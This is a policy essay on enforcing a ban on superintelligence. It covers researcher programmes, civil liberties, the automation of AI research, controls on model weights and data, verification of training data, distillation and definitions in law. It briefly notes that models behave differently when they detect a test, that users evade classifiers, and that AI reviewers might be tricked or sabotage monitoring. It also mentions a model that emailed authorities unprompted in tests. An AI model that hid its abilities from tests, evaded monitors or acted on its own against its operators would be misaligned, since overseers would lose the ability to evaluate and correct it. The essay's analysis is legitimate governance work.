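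Paying AI researchers would cost far more than paying Russian physicists did. If a government paid each of the 5,000 people at the top companies $500,000 a year, it would spend $2.5 billion a year, about three times what the ISTC had spent on all its projects by 2013. If those 5,000 are among the 70,000 conference-goers, paying $150,000 each to the other 65,000 would add $9.75 billion a year. The total would be about $12.3 billion a year, or $123 billion over ten years. These salaries are assumptions, and the total leaves out offices, equipment and administration.

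Some researchers now earn far more than this. In 2025, Meta reportedly offered OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million or more, each enough to pay 200 people $500,000 for a year. But companies make such offers because the work is legal and they expect to profit. Under a ban, the government would mainly have to outbid other legal employers, which would pay much less. It might still lose a few people to a state with a covert project, which could afford to pay each researcher a fortune if it wanted only 50.

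The wider programme looks like poor value because many of the 70,000 could find other work without help, and some never had skills that a covert project would want. An open-ended offer would also reward people for learning how to build dangerous AI, so the government would have to limit it to those who qualified before a fixed date. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that weapons skills fade when people stop using them, but even under the smaller programme, researchers paid to work in a neighbouring field would keep many of theirs. Paying them for work further from AI would be safer, though fewer would accept.

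### The civil-liberties objection

Nearly everyone under this kind of monitoring would be innocent, and a programme covering 70,000 people would produce many cases like that of Peierls. People would have to explain their careers to foreign officials, and perhaps ask permission to travel, because of a subject they had once studied. Immigrants would probably come under the most suspicion. Researchers might also avoid lawful work that could attract an inspector's attention, or keep quiet about flaws in the ban.

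Scher, who favours a ban, warns that governments could misuse some of these measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Scher and colleagues propose limiting the authorities' powers to narrow purposes, having several countries control those powers, and making their use transparent. Inspectors' reports would leave out as much private information as possible. Scher and colleagues also argue that going without a ban would be worse for liberty, because if a company built a superintelligence and managed to control it, perhaps one to ten people would hold unprecedented power.

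That argument will persuade only people who think superintelligence is likely to arrive without a ban. It also does not show that the safeguards would work, and two of them conflict. The draft's notes suggest protecting secrets with a rule used by intelligence agencies, under which nobody may pass on shared information without permission from the agency that supplied it. According to the notes themselves, this can keep information even from oversight bodies. A researcher who lost her job because of a foreign intelligence report might never learn what was in it, and the judge who heard her appeal might not either. Governments could reduce this risk by letting a court with security clearance see the evidence and by ending each person's monitoring after a fixed period unless the court renewed it.

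Keeping the powers narrow would become harder as the computing power needed to build superintelligence fell. A court could review 5,000 cases individually, but not 10 million, so officials would have to rely on automatic surveillance of ordinary people's computers. Scher calls checking compliance with a research ban one of the weak points of the plan. He is reassured by the small number of top researchers, but only "as long as it's mainly humans that you're worried about and not AIs".

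## What happens to these controls when AI systems do the research?

A government can control researchers because they have careers, passports and freedom to lose. An *AI-R&D-capable model*, meaning one that can do a substantial part of AI research, has none of these. Anyone who holds such a model can run as many copies as their chips allow. The copies need no security clearances, and a hostile government cannot bribe or detain them.

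Whistleblowers would be a weaker safeguard if AI systems did the research. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude Opus 4 had sometimes tried, in tests, to email the authorities or the press about apparent wrongdoing, but the people running a covert project could disconnect a model from the internet or retrain it. They would also need fewer human staff, so fewer people could report them. If each member of a project has a 1-in-100 chance of reporting it, and they decide independently, the chance that someone does is 87% with 200 members and 10% with 10.

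Scher concludes that most AI research needs both human experts and compute until models become good enough, after which "only compute is needed". The amount of compute might be small. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion of its parameters to produce each token (a word or part of one), which takes roughly 7.4×10¹⁰ operations. Chips generate text less efficiently than they train models, but sixteen H100s running at 5% of their top speed could still produce about 21,600 tokens a second, enough for some 430 copies writing 50 tokens a second each, around the clock. By comparison, Scher's guess about how far a ban would reduce research effort implied that 50 to 500 people from the top companies would continue working.

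DeepSeek-V3 could not do those people's jobs, so the example shows only how little hardware a capable model of that size would need. Running the model would also leave the chips no time for experiments. Whitfill and Wu's data are consistent with two answers to whether researchers can make up for missing chips. If they cannot, 430 tireless researchers with no chips for experiments would achieve little.

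### How much AI research do AI systems do now?

In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing an index of how much of its research and development its Claude models do. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, and Anthropic says that Claude "leads" the work. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. The index measures who does the work, and a company could automate much of it without making discoveries any faster.

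In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of AI work for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or about $150,000 over a working year. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up very little of what the systems wrote. OpenAI cautions that the pace of research probably won't rise as fast as these measures.

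The best public evidence on the pace of AI development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), written after 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. Since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI but considered that share very uncertain. It thought the overall acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times (Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) gives both the 80% share and this range).

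There are several reasons for caution. The benchmarks consist of tasks that are easy to check, and AI may improve faster at these than at research. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid speeding up competitors, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

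Staff surveys are weaker evidence. In informal polls, employees using Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, yet the company's measured progress only doubled. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, its framing, and its reliance on people's poor judgement of how much AI helps them. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputed a claim that the Mythos model had quadrupled productivity. Redwood guessed, with low confidence, that AI helped about as much as if everyone worked 1.55 times as fast.

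METR concluded that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", which METR took to mean that this could change soon.

How close this comes to danger depends partly on where the threshold is set. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, went further after reading her colleagues' findings. She wrote that Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed already,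 in a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

A ban could run into trouble well before AI can do research alone. Ten good scientists running a covert project could choose the research questions themselves, and would need AI only to write code, run experiments and reproduce published methods. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems went from about 20% success in 2024 to nearly perfect scores fifteen months later on CORE-Bench, a test in which a model must reproduce a paper's results from its code and data. So if such a project could get hold of current models, they could probably already replace many of the engineers it would otherwise have to recruit.

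### Controls on models instead of people

Governments could try to stop anyone from training a model capable of AI R&D. Scher suggests requiring every new model to score below a set level on tests of AI research, and limiting the amount of code in its training data. Inspectors would have to know about the training run, and the tests would have to show what a model cannot do. No current test can show this, because a model may have abilities that the testers failed to bring out, and newer models increasingly behave differently when they detect a test. Training a model that can help with AI research also presumably takes less compute than training a superintelligence. A violator with hidden chips could therefore train the research model first, so this control would stop working earlier than the compute limit it was supposed to replace.

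If such models already exist, governments could try to keep their weights from spreading. Companies would have to protect the weights better and stop releasing them for download. Countries could also agree on export controls. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group that coordinates controls on arms and sensitive technology, did this in 2013 for software used to break into computers. Unlike the other replacements, keeping weights from spreading does not require inspectors to know where the world's chips are. But it has to succeed every time, since nobody can recall a copied file, and Scher doubts that any company's security would stop a well-resourced government.

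The American export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026 are the closest thing to a precedent for controlling access to a model. A letter led Anthropic to suspend both models, and this cut off access because customers reached them through Anthropic's own servers. It would not have stopped people from using a model they had already downloaded. The letter was also aimed at foreigners, so Americans could have kept using the models for AI research if Anthropic had been able to tell which customers were foreign. The government withdrew the controls after 18 days, so there is little evidence of how they would have worked over several years.

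While a model stays on a company's servers, software can screen everything it does. A classifier, which sorts text into categories, would check users' requests and the model's answers and flag anything that looked like restricted research. Many AI companies already screen for other prohibited uses, and Scher expects that adding AI research to the list would be fairly easy. Proving to a foreign inspector that the screening covered every chip would be much harder. Users could also disguise restricted work, just as they already get around other safeguards.

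Governments could allow chips to run only approved models instead of judging each request. Scher prefers a list of permitted models to a list of forbidden ones because it is hard to rule out that an unfamiliar model could do AI research. Violators could also get around a list of forbidden models by switching to others. After OpenAI restricted its Astra model on 7 August, the computing power it devoted to models of that class fell by 59.2% in a week, but its researchers' switch to other models offset about 85% of the fall. A list of permitted models would require each chip to prove which model it was running, which today's chips cannot readily do, partly because companies keep the details of their hardware and software secret. The closest precedent is the software meant to stop people copying films and music, which Scher notes has a poor record.

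Screening and approved-model lists apply only to chips that inspectors can reach. Suppose the world had 20 million H100-equivalents and inspectors monitored 99.9% of them. The remaining 20,000 would be enough for 1,250 clusters of 16. Inspectors could ignore clusters of that size when dangerous training required a huge data centre, but each could now run a few hundred artificial researchers. The controls would therefore work only if inspectors could find every dangerous cluster, yet a ban would turn to them because inspectors could no longer do so.

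Monitoring the large data centres would still prevent some violations. A covert project might develop a new method on the few chips it owns, then try to use it in a much larger training run on someone else's chips. Scher proposes that inspectors, or AI systems working for them, check the code of every training run on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods. This could stop a project whose method still needed a large cluster, but not one that could finish the work on its own chips.

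### Why the starting date matters

The MIRI draft is meant to take effect before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research. Scher and colleagues warn that developments during a delay could make robust verification impossible. In 2025 they cited independent experts whose median forecasts for automated AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033.

If a ban began while only a few companies held models capable of AI research, governments would know whom to deal with. They could guard the weights, screen how the models were used, and forbid new training. They would also have to revise the draft's promise that people could keep using existing AI, because some existing models would be dangerous. If a ban began after someone had published the weights of a capable model, people in many countries would already have copies. Governments could still make possession a crime, but someone with a copy and 16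 uninspected chips would have a model to do the research and the equipment for it.

The time between those two situations may be short. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models had matched the best closed ones about three months later on average. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) found that by March 2026 the top closed model led the top open-weight one by 3.3% on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers, up from 0.5% in August 2024. These votes are a poor guide to research ability, and the percentage lead cannot be converted into months.

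Comparing released models also understates how far ahead the big companies' internal models are. METR learned of an Anthropic model that had finished training in July and was still unreleased in early November. If open-weight models typically trail released ones by three months, they would trail this one by at least six. Governments might therefore have half a year or a little more to act after the first model capable of AI R&D is trained and before a similarly capable one can be downloaded. But they would have to know that the first model existed, and the company that trained it could have kept it secret.

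Waiting also uses up the compute margin. METR's 1.9-fold acceleration measures overall progress, including the part that comes from more training compute, which did not speed up. If half of the earlier progress came from compute and half from methods and data, then methods and data must have improved 2.8 times as fast as before to produce the whole acceleration. An R that had been falling threefold a year would now fall about 22-fold a year, and each year of delay would use up 2.8 of the 8.4 years the limit was expected to last in the earlier example. The half-and-half split is only an assumption. The estimate also describes one company that keeps its best methods to itself, so R would fall more slowly for a violator without them.

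### Is it easier to monitor machines than people?

Scher observes that monitoring AI systems raises fewer moral and legal objections than monitoring people. An AI agent has no family for a government to threaten, it has no legal right to refuse to answer questions, and nobody has to justify recording everything it does at work.

Monitoring AI agents can also require few staff. About 30,000 agents worked on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and software screened each action before an agent carried it out, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The software blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. A separate system flagged around 100,000 records a week for further automated review and, Mint reported, passed only about 50 of the most serious to people. A few employees could read that many,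 whereas interviewing 70,000 human researchers once a year would take 700 officials, on the assumptions used earlier.

Anthropic chose to install its system, which monitors the company's own agents for misbehaviour. Screening for restricted research would mostly involve reading conversations between models and people who had not agreed to be monitored. It would probably flag the hospital team with the faster optimiser. Scher would limit the intrusion by having the software report only what bears on compliance, with human reviewers seeing a case only when necessary. Inspectors would then depend on AI systems to enforce a ban on more capable ones, and would need evidence that nobody could trick the reviewing models and that the models were not sabotaging the reviews.

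A company that obeyed the law could accept all this at modest cost. A covert project would not send its records to anyone, and Scher thinks that whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be the most effective way to find one. Automation would leave fewer people who could become whistleblowers, or whom the agencies could recruit or overhear.

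## Could limits on data take the place of limits on compute?

A covert project that used AI for most of its work would still need data to train its models. Scher argues that a durable halt would have to restrict data as well as compute and algorithms. Some data is scarce, but unlike chips, it can be copied for almost nothing, so limiting data would not be a good substitute for limiting chips.

### Five kinds of data

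Language models learn first from web text, which programs collect automatically and developers filter for quality. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human text was around 300 trillion tokens, about 20 times what DeepSeek-V3 trained on. At four bytes a token, DeepSeek-V3's training text would take up about 60 terabytes, or a few large hard drives. The non-profit Common Crawl has given away archives of the web for well over a decade, so no government could recall this material.

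Specialist data is scarcer. Hospitals, banks and publishers hold some of it, and contractors such as Surge AI and Mercor pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to write more, often as worked answers to hard questions. Most of it is private, so a government could order the holders to guard or delete it. The order would also have to cover AI companies that had already bought copies.

Anyone with a capable open-weight model can generate text. The 16 H100s in the earlier example would generate 21,600 tokens a second, or about 680 billion a year. Confiscating the text would achieve little if people still had the model, because they could use it to generate more.

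In distillation, developers train one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The company running the stronger model can refuse to serve a suspicious customer, but it can't take back answers it has already sent.

The last kind of data is the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever worked. A task might include faulty software and tests that pass only when the model has repaired it. AI companies and their contractors keep many of the best tasks private, which makes this kind the easiest of the five to restrict. But other tasks are already public, and the American company Prime Intellect opened a website for sharing them in August 2025.

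### How the rules would work

Scher suggests limiting code to 5% of training tokens to keep models from becoming good at AI research. An inspector would check compliance by using a classifier to label which pieces of the training data are code, then counting the tokens in those pieces.

A cap on the share of code in training data would still allow a lot of code. A model with 10 billion parameters could train on 16 trillion tokens and stay just under the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. A 5 per cent cap would let 800 billion of those tokens be code. OpenAI's Codex, the 2021 model that made AI programming assistants practical, trained on 100 billion. A developer could also meet the cap by adding ordinary prose, so the rule would need to limit the total amount of code as well. Officials would then have to decide whether to count the code a model writes for itself while practising.

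Scher suggests limiting how much model-generated text developers may use, or which models may produce it. Inspectors could look for such text with detection software, but if the software wrongly flagged 2% of human writing, a dataset with no machine-written text would seem to contain 2%, and officials could not enforce a limit much below that. Checking which model wrote a text is harder still, unless the model's developer has added a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) found that one such watermark carried over to a second model trained on the marked text, but a violator would use a model without a watermark.

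Officials could also list the subjects that training data may cover. Screening by subject takes little computing power. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology. They searched every document for suspicious terms and used a small classifier to check those that contained at least two. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that training did. But dangerous biology is a fairly narrow subject, whereas AI research relies on mathematics, statistics and programming, which permitted models need for many other purposes.

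Companies would protect the practice tasks with ordinary security, keeping them on guarded computers, letting few employees see them and no longer selling them. Scher expects this to delay a covert project at first, because outsiders would have only what the open-source community knew, which is perhaps several months behind the leading companies. But these measures would give inspectors no continuing assurance that the project had not caught up.

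### Can an inspector tell which data trained a model?

A developer could show inspectors one dataset and secretly train on another. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) named this problem "Proof-of-Training-Data" and proposed a way to detect the substitution. The developer gives inspectors the data, the training code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training.

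The main test relies on the fact that, for a short time, a model predicts text it has just trained on better than similar text it has never seen. The inspector takes a sample of the data that the developer claims to have used just before each checkpoint. If the claim is true, the model's advantage in predicting that sample should jump at that checkpoint and then slowly fade.

The developer must also derive the model's starting parameters and the order of the data from a hash, a short code calculated from the whole dataset. Changing one character of the dataset would scramble the order, so the developer couldn't easily invent a harmless dataset afterwards that fits the same checkpoints. If a stretch of training looks suspicious, the inspector repeats it and compares the result with the developer's checkpoint.

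With a 1% sample, these tests used 1.3% as much computing power as the training itself, not counting any repeated stretches of training. They detected when developers had spliced two training runs together or made up checkpoints. But an inspector can't test a model's memory of data he doesn't know about. Choi and colleagues could detect secret additions only by noticing that the model had changed too much between two checkpoints and repeating that stretch. They concede that this would miss a modest amount of extra data added in a few places. The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the data in advance, so it can't cover the practice tasks, which would be the easiest kind of data to lock up.

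*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) goes somewhat further than an earlier study whose largest test model had a billion parameters. Its software records a compact fingerprint of the model and its data at every training step, adds it to a signed chain, and repeats occasional steps to check them. An inspector with access to the model and its data can then check whether training included or left out a particular text. For a model with 2 billion parameters, this made training take at most 19% longer. The faster version relies on the developer being unable to tamper with the recording software, but a government that wanted to cheat could assign its best engineers to do so.

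Rivals such as the United States and China would prefer a mathematical proof that revealed no secrets. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls proving an entire training run "prohibitively expensive" for current language models, and instead proves a finished model's test score. The developer locks in the model, the inspector then chooses test questions, and the developer proves the score without revealing the model. The main calculations for a 13-billion-parameter model took 131 seconds. This method would suit a ceiling on test scores better than a rule about data, though it could not show that the score reflected the model's full ability.

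None of this is ready for the largest training runs. According to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026), two training runs with the same data rarely produce identical models, and neither statistical checks that allow for this variation nor secure hardware that certifies the training exists yet at that scale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a substantial but narrowing gap between today's secure hardware and hardware that could resist a state with physical access to it. Even perfect versions of these tools would help only with declared training runs.

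### Does leaving data out remove an ability for good?

Filtering dangerous texts out of training data works better than most safeguards that developers add after training. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and found that those trained without the dangerous biology texts knew much less about the subject but were just as capable in other areas. The filtered models also withstood retraining on up to 300 million tokens of the removed material, more than ten times as much as models with other safeguards could withstand.

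The retraining used less than a thousandth of the 550 billion tokens in the models' original training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such attack would cost under $100, provided the attacker had suitable text and knew how to use it. It would take about ten hours on a single modern chip, or 40 minutes on 16.

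Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of words, leaving viral proteins out of the training data. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins (95% confidence interval 13 to 60%). For other proteins, they improved 99% as much. So filtering mattered more in larger models, which is encouraging for a ban. But training the largest filtered model on the missing proteins restored its ability to predict viral sequences, and this cost $47 to $79.

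Undoing the filter cost more for larger models. If the cost kept rising in proportion to size, undoing the filter on a model 200 times larger would cost roughly $9,000 to $16,000. Nobody has tested this, and the true figure could be several times higher, but even then a small company could afford it.

Both estimates assume that the attacker has the missing data. A filter can therefore last only if the data it removes is hard to find, and computer code is among the most widely copied data. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use dangerous knowledge when someone supplied it in the prompt. An AI system trained without AI research papers could likewise read them while it worked, if it had the general skill to follow them.

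### Can companies stop others from copying their models?

AI companies already have strong commercial reasons to stop competitors from distilling their models, but they have struggled to do so. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary heavy user could easily reach.

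The accusations grew after Anthropic took action. On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA jointly warned of "industrial-scale" campaigns by Chinese companies, which had spread their requests across different AI providers and cloud services to avoid detection (Financial Express, *What is AI distillation*). According to ThePrint, Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories in its own September report and linked the largest campaign to Alibaba. One case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) involved the company's most advanced class of models.

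China called the claims unfounded and said that distillation was common throughout the industry. Companies do routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models, and Fortune (2026) describes a long-running argument about the line between standard practice and fraud. Anthropic has an interest in portraying its competitors as thieves. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the published figures do not show how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI.

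Better account screening would not solve the problem. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have also been buying conversation records from people with legitimate accounts. The AI company sees only a normal customer, who later sells the answers.

Detecting a copy afterwards is easier. In *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), researchers planted a fingerprint in a model's answers to school mathematics problems. When such problems made up 5% of the data used to train a copy, the copy gave the telltale response to 57 of 100 test questions, more than the 22 needed to identify it. This could support a lawsuit or sanctions against a company that sold the copy, but it would not help against a covert project, which would never let an outsider question its model.

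A ban would limit what distillation could achieve, because distillation mainly passes on abilities that a stronger model already has. If nobody built stronger models, there would be nothing more advanced to copy. But distillation could still give a covert project a good research model with very little computing power. In early 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues at Stanford and elsewhere trained an open-weight model on 1,000 problems with worked reasoning from a Google model. After 26 minutes of training on 16 H100s, the new model, s1, beat an early version of OpenAI's o1 on competition mathematics.

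### Would a shortage of data hold back a covert project?

Nobody has a good measurement of how much recent progress has come from data. Gundlach and colleagues, who measured the gains from better algorithms, say that the role of data still needs much more study. Individual results suggest that data matters. In 2024, the DataComp-LM project trained a model on more carefully filtered web text. The model scored 6.6 percentage points higher on a broad test of knowledge than the previous best model with openly published data, while using 40% less compute.

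The value of data controls depends heavily on how much of the yearly fall in R comes from better data, which has not been measured. If the share were half, measured on a logarithmic scale, and a ban stopped all improvement in data, the 8.4 years in the earlier example would become 16.8. If the share were only a tenth, they would become 9.3. Both figures are too high, because no ban could stop every improvement.

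People also learn from far less data than today's models do. A 13-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while DeepSeek-V3 trained on around 100,000 times as many. Children also learn by seeing, touching and experimenting, and evolution has prepared their brains, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. But it shows that a better learning method might need very little text, in which case a limit on data would fail for the same reason as a limit on compute.

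The best case for controlling data rests on the practice tasks. Good ones take experts a long time to write, and relatively few companies supply them. The Information reported in 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them in a year. A private group could not match that spending. If governments restricted access to the existing collections early, the group would have to start from whatever was public.

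However, models can now write many of the tasks themselves. In 2025, SWE-smith generated 50,000 programming tasks from 128 public collections of code, largely by having software introduce bugs for a model to fix. This works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, which are the skills a covert project would want most for AI research. It works less well for tasks such as negotiating a contract or planning a medical trial, where an expert has to judge the result.

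Data controls could therefore delay a covert project but not replace a limit on compute. They would be most useful if they began before the private collections leaked, and against groups that could not afford to build their own. A government could secretly hire the experts to write tasks, so the controls would delay it only until they had written enough.

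## Can a law ban a capability instead of an input?

A limit on any one input to AI development, such as chips, methods, researchers or data, can go out of date once developers learn to manage with less of it. A *capability-based prohibition* avoids this by banning the capability itself, whatever compute, data or method produced it. If the number of chips needed to build a superintelligence fell from 100,000 to 16, building one would still be the same crime, and Parliament would not have to amend the law.

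In principle, the law would also leave most AI alone. The hospital team with the faster optimiser could keep using it, as long as its models only read scans. But legislators have to define the forbidden systems, and officials have to work out whether a particular system fits the definition.

### What the proposals would forbid

Sobel's British bill began as ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. That draft defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can neutralise, get around or undermine the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not mention the system's intelligence or compare it with humans. The version Sobel introduced defines the term in almost identical words, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

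In the United States, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that preceded Sanders and Casar's bill, proposed to ban any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. It also proposed to ban any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. By the day they introduced the bill, the sponsors had dropped "match". Their press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains.

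The two definitions would cover different systems. A program that excelled only at hacking could count as a superintelligence in Britain, but it would not meet the American definition, which compares systems with humans. A system that outperformed people in most academic subjects but could not resist the police might be illegal in the United States and legal in Britain.

ControlAI has not settled on one definition of superintelligence either. Its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* defines superintelligence as systems that can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability. Miotti describes it as swarms of fully autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity. He says ControlAI has also shared a draft bill with congressional offices. Trump has ordered his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government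 documents, Common Dreams reported, so American officials may soon be using the word for ordinary chatbots.

The October 2025 statement called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", a demand quoted in a draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026). The statement is much shorter than a bill, and its signatories did not say who would judge whether scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, or what would happen to someone who ignored the ban.

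Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the statement, offered a more detailed test in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would put the strictest rules on systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, because they could replace people instead of helping them. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a chatbot is general but mostly waits for instructions. But a short program that feeds a chatbot's answers back to it as new instructions is enough to make it far more autonomous. Aguirre's outright prohibition still relies on compute limits, with caps of 10²⁷ FLOP for training a system and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running it.

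| Proposal | What it would forbid | Who decides | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's British draft | Developing superintelligence, intentionally or recklessly; helping others to develop it; deploying or operating it | The Home Secretary makes the detailed rules, and a jury decides guilt | Up to life in prison; for companies, a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
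| Sanders and Casar | Developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence, or attempting to get around the ban | A new federal department, advised by scientists, and the courts | Up to 20 years in prison; some people could instead face a 10-year ban from the industry; companies could face dissolution |
| October 2025 statement | Developing superintelligence | Nobody named | None |
| Aguirre | Exceeding the compute caps | Regulators and courts | Developers of systems that combine all three traits would pay for any harm, even if they had been careful |

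The American bill forbids more acts than its sponsors' summary lists. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* also includes acquiring and distributing, which would matter if someone leaked a finished system. The British draft does not make it an offence to keep a copy of a superintelligence without running it, although a court that convicted its developer would normally have to order the weights destroyed. The American sponsors use "corporate death penalty" to mean forced dissolution, as MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains.

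### Could AI law copy the weapons conventions?

Diplomats faced a similar drafting problem decades ago. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans any biological agent or toxin of a type, or in a quantity, that has no peaceful justification, rather than listing forbidden germs. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans toxic chemicals in general, except for purposes such as industry, farming and medicine. For example, it allows a waterworks to use chlorine but bans chlorine bombs. Lawyers call this approach the *general-purpose criterion*.

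The criterion covers weapons that nobody had thought to list. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, with a Novichok nerve agent. Member states did not add Novichoks to the chemical convention's lists until 2019, but using one as a weapon was already illegal. The lists are still useful because they tell inspectors which factories to visit. The biological convention has the same criterion but no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme after joining it.

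Purpose is a good test for weapons because it separates dangerous activity from harmless activity and leaves evidence. If a factory holds tonnes of a nerve-agent ingredient and has no customers for it, its managers have to explain why. But a company building a superintelligence could truthfully say that it wanted to cure cancer, and people who favour a ban would still fear it because they expect it to lose control of what it builds. Pinsent Masons reported that Sobel told the Commons superintelligence would be "an entity in its own right", not a tool.

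For this reason, ControlAI's draft explicitly rules out defending a charge of intentionally developing superintelligence on the grounds that the work was meant to produce benefits or was a sideline to other research. An AI law can avoid a fixed list, as the conventions do, but it has to define what it forbids by what a system can do. Inspectors have no way to measure an ability that is comparable to weighing a stock of chemicals.

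### Is superintelligence too vague to ban?

Some critics think no definition will work. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, dismissed the October 2025 statement as too vague to turn into policy. The published descriptions of the American definition, for example, do not say which humans a system has to exceed. A model that beats the average adult at most written examinations might already qualify, or the definition might require a model to beat the best expert in every field, which might not happen for years.

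The usual reply is that law often relies on judgement. In Britain, a driver commits dangerous driving if their driving falls far below the standard of a competent and careful driver. Parliament has never listed every dangerous manoeuvre, yet a driver who kills someone by driving dangerously can go to prison for life. Under ControlAI's similar test for recklessness, a jury would decide whether a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would have gone ahead.

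That reply is only partly convincing. Jurors know what careful driving is, and judges have decided thousands of cases about it, but nobody has a comparable idea of a careful approach to superintelligence. American courts can also strike down a criminal law if people cannot tell clearly enough what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes posing "a serious potential risk of physical injury". The clause required judges to imagine a typical version of each crime instead of looking at what the defendant had done. The Court added that it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that require juries to assess the risk of real conduct.

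A trial for developing superintelligence would fall somewhere between these. The jury could consider what the defendant had actually done, but would have to judge the abilities of a system that did not exist yet. Prosecuting someone for skipping a legally required precaution would be easier. Under ControlAI's draft, the Home Secretary would prescribe such precautions, including filters on training data, and a developer who ignored them could be presumed reckless.

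Legislators could instead set a threshold for training compute. An earlier proposal in the U.S. Congress, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would cover any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer can check whether a system would exceed that threshold before starting work. But the threshold can go out of date, and the bill would let the responsible secretary propose a new definition of the systems it covers.

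### Can a test show what a model cannot do?

Even with agreed wording, officials would have to find out whether a particular model was legal. In *What AI Evaluations for Preventing Catastrophic Risks Can and Cannot Do* (2024), Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart argue that tests can show that a model is able to do something, but not that it is unable. If a model fails to break into a test computer, for example, the testers may have phrased the request badly or given it the wrong tools.

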